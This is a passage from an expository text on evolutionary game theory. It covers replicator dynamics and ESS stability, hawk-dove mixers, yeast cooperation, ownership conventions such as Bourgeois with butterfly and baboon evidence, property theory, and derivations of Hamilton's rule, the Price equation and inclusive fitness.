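The estimated payoffs had the expected circular pattern. When one colour dominated a population, it was the least successful of the three, which pulls the population towards a mixture. The fitted model reproduced the observed oscillations of four to five years, which earlier estimates had not. Hot summers also had an effect. The four populations began with different mixtures of colours, but the climate brought their cycles into step within ten generations.

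Friedman and colleagues assumed that three versions of one gene produce the three colours. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) have since found only two versions, one of which can produce more than one colour. The circular pattern still holds, but the estimated payoffs are less certain because the colours do not all breed true, as the equation requires them to.

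Lizards can also violate the assumption that there is no mutation. European wall lizards also had three colour forms, which had coexisted for about a million years. Uller (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, reports that a new white-throated form has upset this balance. A mixture that is stable against changes in the shares of its existing types may not withstand a new type.

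### Rest points, equilibria and stable strategies

To compare the equation with Nash equilibria and ESSs, one can read a mixed strategy as a list of shares. The strategy of escalating half the time then corresponds to a population with equal numbers of hawks and doves. Hofbauer and Sigmund list four connections, sometimes called the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, a state in which the shares do not change.
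- If every population that starts close enough to a rest point stays close to it, the rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population that starts with every strategy present converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a player who deviates alone from a Nash equilibrium is always strictly worse off, the equilibrium attracts all nearby states.

None of these statements is true in reverse. A population of all cooperators in the donation game is at rest because it has no defectors to multiply, but it is not in a Nash equilibrium. The mixture of three quarters stag hunters is a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable.

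Under the replicator equation, a population at an ESS stays there, and nearby populations converge to it. The proof uses a quantity that grows until the population reaches the ESS. If the ESS uses strategy i with probability p_i, this quantity is the product of the population shares x_i, each raised to the power p_i. It is largest when the shares match the ESS. Its proportional growth rate is the payoff the ESS would earn in the current population minus the population's average payoff, which is positive near an ESS. In the hawk-dove game the product is the square root of x(1 − x), and its proportional growth rate is 2(x − 1/2)², which is the advantage of the half-and-half strategy M in the second condition for an ESS.

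Apart from borderline cases, an ESS that uses every available strategy, such as the even split of hawks and doves, attracts a population even after a large disturbance. Taylor and Jonker remarked that the same is true of any ESS, but the stag hunt is a counterexample, because all-stag and all-hare are both ESSs and each attracts only some starting mixes of the two strategies.

The result also depends on continuous time. Taylor and Jonker describe a version of rock-scissors-paper in which a draw slightly reduces both players' payoffs. An equal mix of the three strategies is then an ESS, and in continuous time the population slowly spirals in to it. If the shares change once per generation instead, each step overshoots the continuous path and the population moves away from the equal mix.

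Some states attract nearby populations without being ESSs. Taylor and Jonker's example has three strategies, with these payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three strategies earn the same when their shares are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, and populations that start nearby spiral in to this point. A mutant that plays strategy 1 with probability 18/35, strategy 2 with probability 17/35 and never plays strategy 3 does as well against the equilibrium mixture as the mixture does against itself. Against other mutants, the mutant earns 2.26 and the mixture earns only 2.24, so the mixture fails the second condition for an ESS.

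It is still stable because the replicator equation includes only pure types. If the invaders are 18 individuals who always play strategy 1 and 17 who always play strategy 2, those playing strategy 2 do much better. The group's composition therefore changes as soon as it begins to grow, and the population circles back to where it started. The group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members transferred some of their fitness to the others. A mutant that plays both strategies avoids this problem because all its offspring inherit the whole mixture.

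Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem about populations whose pure and mixed types can be combined so that their average behaviour matches a given strategy. The strategy is an ESS if and only if, in every such population, the average returns to it after starting close enough. Being an ESS is thus a more demanding standard than stability among pure types, although the two standards agree in games with two pure strategies. Taylor and Jonker nevertheless expected biologists to go on using the ESS, partly because it is easy to check and needs no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth.

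### Mixers and mixtures

A population that plays the hawk-dove game can contain pure hawks, pure doves and mixers, which are animals that escalate half the time. As long as there are as many pure hawks as pure doves, half of all moves are hawkish, every type earns 0.5 and none gains on another. The equation therefore has a line of rest points, from a population of only mixers to an even split of pure hawks and pure doves, and it gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

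In a finite population, chance imbalances between hawks and doves increase the share of mixers. Suppose there are 100 animals of each type, and chance changes this to 130 hawks, 70 doves and 100 mixers. Hawks are now too common and do badly, while doves do well, and the mixers' growth rate is halfway between the two. Because hawks outnumber doves, their losses outweigh the doves' gains, and the two pure types together shrink as a share of the population. By the time hawks and doves are equally common again, a population of 300 contains about 103 mixers. An accidental excess of doves would have the same effect, since the more common pure type always does worse.

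Some theorists had concluded from arguments of this kind that mixers were practically certain to take over a large population. Carl Bergstrom and Peter Godfrey-Smith contradicted this in 1998 with simulations in which mixers won more often than not, but their chance of winning did not approach certainty as the population grew. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explain why in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*.

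In their model, the population has a fixed size. Two animals meet at random and one replaces the other, with the odds slightly in favour of the type that currently has the higher payoff. Selection quickly returns the population to the line of rest points whenever chance pushes it off, so the outcome depends on how the population drifts along the line. Each push and return slightly favours the mixers, as in the example of the 300 animals. But the pushes also move the population along the line at random, and sometimes the mixers die out before the pure types do. A larger population weakens this random movement and the bias towards mixers equally, because the same pushes cause both. The probability that the mixers outlast the pure types therefore levels off below one as the population grows.

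If a population starts with equal numbers of hawks, doves and mixers, and C = 2V as in the running example, Nunn and colleagues' formula gives the mixers about an even chance of taking over, compared with one in three without selection. If the mixers die out, hawks and doves coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population their mixture is practically permanent unless a new mutant appears.

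Mutation further favours mixers. The chance that a single mixer arising among hawks and doves will take over is roughly inversely proportional to the population size. A hawk or dove arising among mixers has a vanishingly small chance by comparison. If these three types were the only ones possible, mixers should therefore dominate in the long run.

Evolution may also produce animals that escalate with some other probability. Nunn and colleagues found that if every animal escalates less than half the time, selection for escalating more often becomes stronger as the population grows, and the probability of escalating stays very close to one half in large populations. Once some pure hawks are present, this selection no longer strengthens with population size. The less aggressive animals' probability of escalating can then drift far from one half, and a lasting difference between peaceful and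 aggressive types can arise by chance.

### Producers and cheats in yeast

Jeff Gore and colleagues observed two competing strategies settle into coexistence in a laboratory experiment on baker's yeast, published in 2009. Yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. When it has only sucrose, it can make an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into those two sugars. This happens near the cell wall, and according to the 2013 commentary *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar. The rest drifts away, and any nearby cell can eat it. Producers therefore use up resources making invertase, while other cells get almost all of the benefit.

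Gore and colleagues created a strain of cheats that could not make invertase and grew it together with producers. In most of the experiments the two strains converged to a stable mixture, whereas in the donation game the cheats would have taken over.

The 1 per cent that a producer keeps can explain this if extra sugar benefits a cell less when it already has plenty. When producers are rare, sugar is scarce, and even the small amount a producer keeps outweighs the burden of making the enzyme. When producers are common, every cell is well fed, and cheats do better because they don't make the enzyme. The difference in payoff therefore changes sign as producers spread, as it does for hawks. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay there all night. The payoffs have the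 same order as in hawk-dove, with the cheat in place of the hawk.

Whether wild yeast plays this game is less clear. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, says that about a tenth of yeast strains are cheats. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 strains they examined from natural habitats made invertase. The only variants were three strains from sugary nectar, which had extra copies of the gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences between strains may therefore reflect the amount of sucrose in their surroundings rather than cheating. The laboratory result is good evidence that this kind of game leads to coexistence, but not that cheats and producers coexist in nature.

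Further experiments with yeast suggested that cheats are not always a burden on everyone else. Meadows describes work by Laurence Hurst and Ivana Gudelj, who started from the finding that a mixture of producers and cheats grew into a larger population than producers did alone. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, the average payoff is highest when there are no hawks.

The replicator equation tracks each strategy's share of the population but ignores the population's size, which is a serious simplification if size affects the payoffs. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Argasinski, Bedi and Broom, 2026) adds population size to the hawk-dove game. In its model, winning a contest yields offspring and fighting carries a risk of death. Each newborn tries one nest site at random and dies if the site is taken. As the population grows,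 winning a contest therefore leads to fewer surviving young, but fights remain just as dangerous.

If the prize is worth half the cost of injury and nearly all nest sites are free, hawks and doves do equally well when half the population are hawks. Once half the sites are taken, they do equally well when a quarter are hawks. A hard winter that kills hawks and doves at the same rate can still change this balance, because it frees nest sites and makes winning more valuable.

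## Ownership and other differences between contestants

Identical animals cannot decide which of them should be the hawk, but real opponents nearly always differ in some visible way. One may be larger or hungrier, or may have arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined a case in which arriving first affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubted that any real difference was entirely without such effects. But if an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, we can explain why intruders leave without assuming that the owner has a large advantage.

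### Bourgeois

Suppose every contest is between an owner and an intruder, both know which is which, and each animal is in each role half the time. Bourgeois is the strategy of playing hawk as owner and dove as intruder. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs against a Bourgeois opponent are:

| | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

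Against Bourgeois, a hawk loses by fighting owners that will not back down, and a dove loses by not defending its own territory against intruders that would have left. Any mixture of the two that ignores roles also earns 0.5. Bourgeois players never fight one another and average 1, so Bourgeois meets the first condition for an ESS. Doves also average 1 among themselves, but unlike Bourgeois players they cannot resist hawks.

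The half-and-half strategy M is no longer an ESS once animals can recognise their roles. Bourgeois earns 0.5 against M, as every strategy does, so whether M is an ESS depends on the second condition. M fails it because M earns only 0.5 against Bourgeois, while Bourgeois earns 1 against itself. A few Bourgeois animals in a population playing M will therefore spread, because they do better than M when they meet one another.

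Ownership can also settle a war of attrition. Maynard Smith observed in 1974 that rational players would toss a coin and let the loser leave at once. He showed that a label such as "first to arrive" can replace the coin. If owners are willing to persist for longer than the prize is worth and intruders give up immediately, each animal earns half the prize's value, v/2, on average. Animals that draw their waiting times from an exponential distribution earn nothing on average.

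The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that no mixed strategy can be an ESS if two opponents always have different roles, a result reprinted in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988). Geritz (2011) gives a short proof, which relies on the fact that an owner never meets another owner. If owners choose at random between two actions, both actions must earn the same, because otherwise owners would do better to always choose one of them. A mutant could always choose the first action as owner and behave like everyone else as intruder. When two mutants meet, the intruder behaves as usual, so the owner earns what any other owner would. The original strategy therefore does no better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself, and fails the second condition for an ESS.

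In the hawk-dove game, such mutants can make owners slightly more aggressive by chance. Intruders then do better to retreat, which makes aggression even more beneficial to owners, and the population moves towards Bourgeois. Selten's result does not cover contests in which both animals can have the same role, such as when each judges the other to be its equal. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) describes attempts to weaken the definition of an ESS so that mixed strategies can qualify even when roles differ.

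### When intruders win

The payoffs equally support the reverse convention, in which everyone plays dove as owner and hawk as intruder. Each animal again earns 1 on average, and a lone hawk or dove earns 0.5, so the convention is an ESS for the same reason as Bourgeois. It seems to be very rare, however. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two reported cases, in a social spider and in a captive fish, the goldeye.

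One reason may be that ownership usually affects the stakes. Suppose the territory is worth 2.4 to its owner, who already knows it well, and 1.6 to the intruder. In a population where everyone escalates half the time, an owner earns 0.8 by escalating and 0.6 by displaying, while an intruder earns 0.2 by escalating and 0.4 by displaying. Selection therefore pushes the population towards Bourgeois. Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for the war of attrition, where the reverse convention can be stable if it is already established but cannot invade a population that ignores roles.

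Another argument against the reverse convention is that an intruder that wins a territory becomes its owner and must give it up to the next arrival, so no animal keeps a territory long enough to breed. The hawk-dove game leaves out this effect because the value of a territory is fixed in the model.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, showed that the same simplification also makes Bourgeois look more stable than it is. The cost of losing a fight is the difference between an animal's prospects after losing and its prospects after retreating. If territories last a long time, only owners can breed and vacancies are rare, an intruder that always retreats will probably never breed, so it has very little to lose even if it dies fighting. If C falls from 4 to 1, a hawk earns 1.25 against Bourgeois, more than the 1 that Bourgeois earns against itself, and respect for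 ownership breaks down.

Grafen called this the desperado effect. It applies to any difference, such as adult size, that leaves some animals permanently on the losing side. It does not apply to a rule that the older animal wins, because a young animal that avoids injury can expect to win when it is older.

Grafen also explained how owners could win most encounters without any convention. An animal looking for a territory has to approach many to find one that is vacant or has a weak owner. It retreats from most and fights seriously for one, so an observer will mostly see owners driving intruders away.

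In a model by Kokko and colleagues, the value of a territory and the prospects of animals without one depend on how everyone behaves. If more intruders fight, more of them die, and waiting for a vacancy becomes a better option for the rest. Owners have no such reason to become more peaceful, since a territory with fewer challengers is worth more. A common outcome is partial respect, in which owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them.

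The reverse convention was still stable whenever full respect for ownership was, but evolution seldom led to it. Kokko and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risks and encounter rates, starting each time from a population in which every animal fought. Fighting continued in 398 cases, full or partial respect for ownership evolved in 592, and the reverse convention evolved in 10. In those 10 cases, owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of animals without territories. These figures depend on the ranges the values came from, so they are not estimates of how common each outcome is in nature.

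### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

Maynard Smith and Parker's first evidence came from two experiments. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges it. Lawrence Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and injured each other, as one would expect of two animals that both behaved as owners. Gilbert never published the study because, according to Yee in the *International Review of Law and Economics*, a virus wiped out the butterflies before he could finish it.

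Hans Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons controlled for differences in strength. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, he did not challenge the first. Kummer later reversed the males' roles with another female, and the male who was with her first again kept her. The winner could not have been the stronger male both times, though Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that the owner might have had slightly more to lose after the effort of forming a bond.

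The best-known evidence comes from speckled wood butterflies that Nick Davies watched near Oxford in the summer of 1976. Males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females. When another male flew in, the two spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left. Whenever Davies removed an owner, a newcomer took over the patch, which showed that intruders did want the patches.

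He then released the original owners, and the newcomer won every time, even after only a few minutes in possession. To check that captivity had not weakened the former owners, Davies released some onto empty patches, which they quickly regained. In about five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed, and when the two males met, they fought for much longer. Davies published the study in 1978 under the subtitle "the resident always wins", and it became the standard example of Bourgeois.

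Later work contradicted it. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports filmed contests that at first averaged 50 to 85 seconds. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which an owner that left for a while usually won its patch back from the male that had moved in. They also cite a cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory fought longer for it.

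Some biologists suggested that resident butterflies won because the sun had warmed them. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested this in experiments on two populations. They rejected both body temperature and arbitrary respect for ownership as explanations, and proposed that more aggressive males accumulate as residents and that each win makes another more likely. The results in *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* fit this explanation, since more active males were more likely to win, while age and body shape mattered little.

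Sunlit patches were also worth more than Davies's brief contests implied. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found that residents obtained about twice as many matings as non-residents in an enclosure with a single sunlit patch. In *Revisiting Davies 1978*, an interview with Sridhar (2018), Davies said that he had accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly and that ownership probably goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He still thought his intruders gave up quickly because patches were plentiful and most males got one eventually. Grafen had likewise excluded these butterflies from the desperado argument, because sunlit patches are short-lived and a male that loses one will soon find another.

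A more radical explanation is that the chases are mistaken courtship rather than fights. Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026) interpret them this way in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, which reviewed experiments on mate recognition and found no evidence that butterflies recognise rivals. Mistaken courtship would explain why neither male attacks the other. One male still ends up with the patch, however, so selection could act on how long each keeps up the chase.

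In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) responded to attempts to show that owners had more to gain. He wrote that they sometimes did, but that this was usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway. His argument defends the model better than it explains any particular species, because a convention can work without a difference in value or strength, but where there is such a difference, it may be the whole explanation. Kokko and colleagues make a stronger case for conventions by pointing out that many studies count only the fights that happen. One study of cichlid fish left out the 95 per cent of encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting.

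### Property as a convention

Bourgeois closely matches a concept that economists and game theorists already had, Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal that assigns an action, and nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light is the usual example. In the hawk-dove game, a coin toss could assign one player to be the hawk and the other the dove, and either would lose by disobeying. In Bourgeois, ownership serves as a naturally occurring signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, in Selten's setting when roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of behaviour that an ESS can produce are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying always lowers a player's payoff.

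Robert Sugden used this reasoning in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) to explain how property could arise without a government. People who repeatedly want the same things are in a hawk-dove game, and any difference between them that they can all recognise could decide who gives way. Once most people defer to possessors, each person does best by doing the same, so the convention is self-enforcing. Possession is a likely basis for such a convention because it is easy to notice and seldom ambiguous.

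Sugden's 1989 article gave the example of a custom for gathering driftwood on the Yorkshire coast. The first person on a stretch of shore after high tide could pile up whatever wood he wanted, and two stones on top of a pile marked it as his. If he had not taken the pile away after two more high tides, anyone could have it.

Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, applied a mixture of Bourgeois and the war of attrition to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. An owner who values a thing more will fight longer for it, so a rival does better to leave it alone. Gintis (2008), in *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property*, argues that the effect probably has a genetic basis, since no plausible cultural norm encourages it, and that most human evolution came before institutions to protect property. Part of the evidence is weaker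 than Gintis thought. The 2007 article, as quoted by Econlib (2013), called Davies's butterfly study "elegant and unambiguous" three years after Kemp and Wiklund had rejected its conclusion.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler measured the endowment effect in a 1990 laboratory study. They gave coffee mugs to half of a group of 44 students and let them trade with the other half. Because chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The typical owner wanted at least $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no such gap for mugs in 2005, when they gave people practice and made their decisions anonymous. The 1990 experiment showed that people were attached to their own possessions, but it didn't show that they respected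 other people's, because nobody could take a mug by force.

In *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, Hodgson (2015) objects that theories like Gintis's explain possession, not property. Possession is control of a thing, whereas property is a right that a legal authority recognises. If people always deferred to whoever holds a thing, a rented flat would go to the tenant and a stolen bicycle to the thief. Property also has uses that possession does not, such as serving as security for a loan.

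A defender of the convention theory can reply that people may use any signal they can all observe, including an entry in a land register. The strategy "fight if you are the registered owner, and otherwise retreat" earns 1 against itself, while a hawk or dove playing against it earns 0.5, as with Bourgeois. The driftwood custom also protected an absent owner without a court. But the game does not explain who keeps the register, how titles are transferred or who settles conflicting claims. Hodgson adds that people obey the law partly because they think it legitimate, and not only because disobeying would leave them worse off.

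The objection therefore shows that these models are not a complete theory of property, but it does not refute their account of how respect for possession can begin. Hodgson accepts that the models give insight into societies where the state is weak or absent. Grafen's argument suggests that a convention among people would most need outside enforcement where the prize is large and some people have no prospect of ever owning anything.

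## How Hamilton's rule is derived

Under random matching, cooperators and defectors in the donation game receive the same help on average, so cooperators' average payoff is lower by the amount they lose in helping. Hamilton's rule gives the departure from random matching needed to offset this loss. In the 1963 letter, Hamilton wrote it as k > 1/r, where k is the recipient's gain b divided by the helper's loss c, and r is the relatedness between them. This is equivalent to rb > c.

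### Siblings in the donation game

Suppose every animal plays the donation game with a full sibling, and each has copied its strategy from one of its two parents with equal probability. The parents are unrelated, and a fraction p of the population cooperates. In half of all sibling pairs, both animals copied the same parent, so they have the same strategy. In the other half, they copied different parents, so a cooperator's sibling cooperates with probability p, just as a stranger would.

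More generally, let r be the chance that two partners got their strategy from the same source. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are:

- cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c
- defector: b(1 − r)p

The difference is rb − c. The terms in p cancel, so when rb > c, selection favors helping whether cooperators are rare or common.

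The value of r for other relatives follows from the pedigree. Half-siblings share one parent, and the chance that both copied that parent is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. For first cousins, each must have copied the parent through whom they are related, and those two parents, who are siblings, must have copied the same grandparent. The chance is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

| Partner | r | rb − c | Lowest b/c at which help breaks even |
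|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | −0.25 | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | −0.625 | 8 |

Cooperation therefore spreads among full siblings but not among half-siblings. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator's full sibling cooperates with probability 3/4 and a defector's with probability 1/4, so cooperators earn 1.25 and defectors 0.75. For half-siblings, the probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8, so cooperators earn 0.875 and defectors 1.125. Under the replicator equation, cooperators who play with full siblings rise from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent in 9.2 units of time.

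The same reasoning limits selfishness. Hamilton concluded that an animal should take food or other resources from a sibling only if it can use at least half of what the sibling loses. It should take them from a half-sibling even if it can use only a quarter.

Fisher had used part of this argument in 1930 to explain why some insect larvae taste bad. A predator has to taste one larva before it learns to avoid the others, so the benefit goes to the victim's brothers and sisters. Fisher noted that protecting a sibling is only half as effective as protecting oneself, but that a larva may have a great many siblings. Hamilton extended the principle to all relatives.

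### The Price equation

The first derivation assumes that strategies are inherited in a particular way. A second, based on the equation George Price published in 1970, shows what r measures in general.

The equation uses two ideas from statistics, covariance and the regression coefficient. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. Each individual lies some distance above or below the population average on each quantity, and the covariance is the average product of these two distances. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which measures how much it varies. A regression coefficient is the slope of the straight line that best fits a scatter diagram of the two quantities. It equals their covariance divided by the variance of the quantity on the horizontal axis.

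Let g_i be 1 if individual i cooperates and 0 if it defects, so that the average of g is p. Individual i leaves w_i copies of itself, and the average is w̄. The cooperators' share in the next generation is then the average of w_i g_i, divided by w̄. Because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, the change in the share is

Δp = Cov(w, g)/w̄.

This is the Price equation for strategies that offspring inherit exactly. A further term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as mutation. The equation does not depend on genes. Price gave the example of a course in which IQ affects students' chance of passing. If the course does not change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who pass.

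Price also suggested using the equation to test evolutionary explanations, such as those for why parrots mimic or dolphins play. One imagines plotting number of offspring against the trait and asks whether the fitted line would slope. If it would not, the explanation is probably wrong. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise considers the equation more useful as a general theory of selection than as a way to predict evolution.

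To get Hamilton's rule, write g_i′ for the strategy of individual i's partner and assume that fitness is a linear function of the two strategies:

w_i = w_0 − c g_i + b g_i′.

The baseline w_0 is the same for everyone, so it has no covariance with anything. Putting the rest into the Price equation gives

w̄ Δp = −c Var(g) + b Cov(g′, g) = (rb − c) Var(g), where r = Cov(g′, g)/Var(g).

The variance is positive as long as both types are present, so cooperators increase exactly when rb is greater than c. Relatedness is the slope of a regression of the partner's strategy on one's own. With only two strategies, this slope is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. In the first derivation, that difference was r + (1 − r)p − (1 − r)p, which equals r.

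*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* gives a similar derivation and credits the biologist David Queller with writing fitness as a linear regression on an individual's own genes and those of its partners. The linear formula assumes that help is worth the same to everyone, which excludes synergy, an extra payoff when both partners cooperate. According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, biologists agree that the rule works when effects on fitness are linear and independent. They disagree about what b and c mean in more complicated cases, where a regression has to estimate them.

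### Relatedness is not shared DNA

People often take r to be the proportion of genes that two individuals share. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that any two people share more than 99 per cent of their genes, so the theory should predict kindness to everyone. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, answered with an argument about evolutionary stability. In a population of animals that help everybody, a rare type that helps only close kin will spread, because its help goes disproportionately to its own type, while the universal helpers' help goes to both types indiscriminately. For the same reason, rare universal helpers will not spread in a population of animals that help only close kin.

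The regression gives the same answer. Suppose 99 per cent of a population cooperates. With random matching, cooperators and defectors both have a cooperating partner 99 per cent of the time, so the slope is zero and the share of cooperators falls. With full siblings, the figures are 99.5 per cent for cooperators and 49.5 per cent for defectors, so the slope is still one half. The rule therefore applies to common genes as well as rare ones, contrary to another widespread belief.

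Even a relatedness of 1 does not guarantee altruism. Dawkins gives the example of lizard species that reproduce without sex, in which every member seems to descend from a single female. The lizards are almost identical genetically, but their common ancestor had no special genes for altruism. If a mutant began to help every lizard it met, most of the benefit would go to lizards without the mutation.

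Shigeyuki Aoki reported in 1977 that some females of the Japanese aphid *Colophina clematis* never reproduce and kill insects that attack the colony. He thought these soldiers were a serious problem for Hamilton's theory. Dawkins pointed out that soldiers almost certainly belong to the same clone as the females they protect, and that the aphids also have sexual generations, which mix genes between clones. Some clones therefore have the genes for producing soldiers and others do not, so a soldier mainly helps aphids that carry those genes.

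Pedigrees only approximate the regression slope. Hamilton wrote in 1963 that the two must be very close if selection is slow. *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold* explains that strong selection changes the combinations of genes among common ancestors, so the pedigree value no longer fully describes a relative. The approximation also fails for a new mutation. A mutant's siblings may not carry it, and several generations must pass before more distant relatives carry it at the expected rates.

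In ants, bees and wasps, relatedness calculated from pedigrees is unusual because males develop from unfertilised eggs and so have a single set of genes. All of a male's sperm are therefore identical, and sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 3/4, whereas a female's relatedness to her own daughters is only 1/2. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, suggested that this might explain why worker castes had evolved several times in this group, since a female could pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than daughters.

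Hamilton saw that multiple mating posed a difficulty, because it lowers the relatedness between a queen's daughters. If she mates equally with n males, their average relatedness is (1/2)(1/2 + 1/n). With two males it is 1/2, so a worker is no more closely related to her sisters than to her own daughters. Honeybee queens were thought to mate with about eight males, which gives a relatedness of only 5/16, yet honeybee workers are highly altruistic.

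### Inclusive fitness

The derivations so far count what an individual receives. A cooperator does well because its partners are more likely to help it. In 1964, Hamilton mainly counted what an individual gives instead. He defined inclusive fitness as the number of adult offspring an animal actually has, with two adjustments. The first removes everything due to its social environment, both help and harm. The second adds the animal's own effects on others' fitness, each multiplied by the animal's relatedness to the individual affected.

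Suppose each of two full siblings would raise 5 young if neither helped the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, their totals are:

| Own strategy | Sibling's strategy | Actual young | Without help received | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number of young an individual actually has depends heavily on what its sibling does, but its inclusive fitness does not. A cooperator's inclusive fitness is always higher than a defector's by rb − c, which is 0.5 in this example.

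Inclusive fitness leaves out the help an individual receives because the helper's total already includes it. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002) shows that the two methods agree when done properly. In the example, cooperators receive 1.5 more than defectors on average because their siblings are more likely to cooperate. Inclusive fitness replaces this 1.5 with half of the 3 that cooperators give, which is also 1.5.

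Hamilton preferred inclusive fitness partly because it made the mathematics easier. Calculating what an animal gives its relatives requires only r, whereas calculating what it receives from them requires the probabilities of all their possible genotypes. A fraction r of the benefit an animal gives goes to copies of its own genes. The remaining 1 − r goes to genes in the proportions they already have in the population, so it can change the speed of selection but not its direction. A gene that helps siblings therefore spreads at half the speed of one that gives its own carriers the same advantage.

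A common mistake is to define inclusive fitness as an animal's own offspring plus all its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. This gives a bird credit for its brother's eight chicks even if it did nothing to help raise them. The mistake can also change the prediction. Among half-siblings, when half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.875 and their partners 2.375, while defectors earn 1.125 and their partners −0.375. Adding a quarter of the partner's payoff gives 1.47 for cooperators and 1.03 for defectors, which wrongly suggests that cooperation will spread.

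In 1971 Hamilton used a related shortcut, adding a fraction of the partner's payoff to each entry in a payoff table. It gave the right answer for his example, but Skyrms constructed another in which it fails. Two clones play a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. The shortcut turns these payoffs into 6, 4, 8 and 8, so each player seems to do best by doing the opposite of the other, and cooperators and defectors should coexist. But clones always meet their own type, so cooperation wins because cooperators get 3 and defectors get only 2.

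The benefit must also lead to reproduction. Dawkins criticised the claim that worker ants pass on their genes by feeding closely related sterile workers. Feeding a sterile sister spreads no genes unless she in turn helps a relative who breeds.

### How cooperators come to meet

Relatedness, defined as a regression slope, can come from any process that brings like strategies together. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* lists family ties, population structure and the recognition of fellow altruists as examples. A gene that affected both generosity and choice of habitat would also produce relatedness, because its carriers would gather in the same places. Kinship is still the most plausible general cause.

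Animals can direct help to kin by recognising them. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected that animals cannot calculate fractions such as 1/8. Dawkins replied that a snail does not need logarithms to grow a spiral shell. Selection only has to produce a rule of thumb, such as feeding anything that squawks in the nest, and cuckoos exploit rules of this sort.

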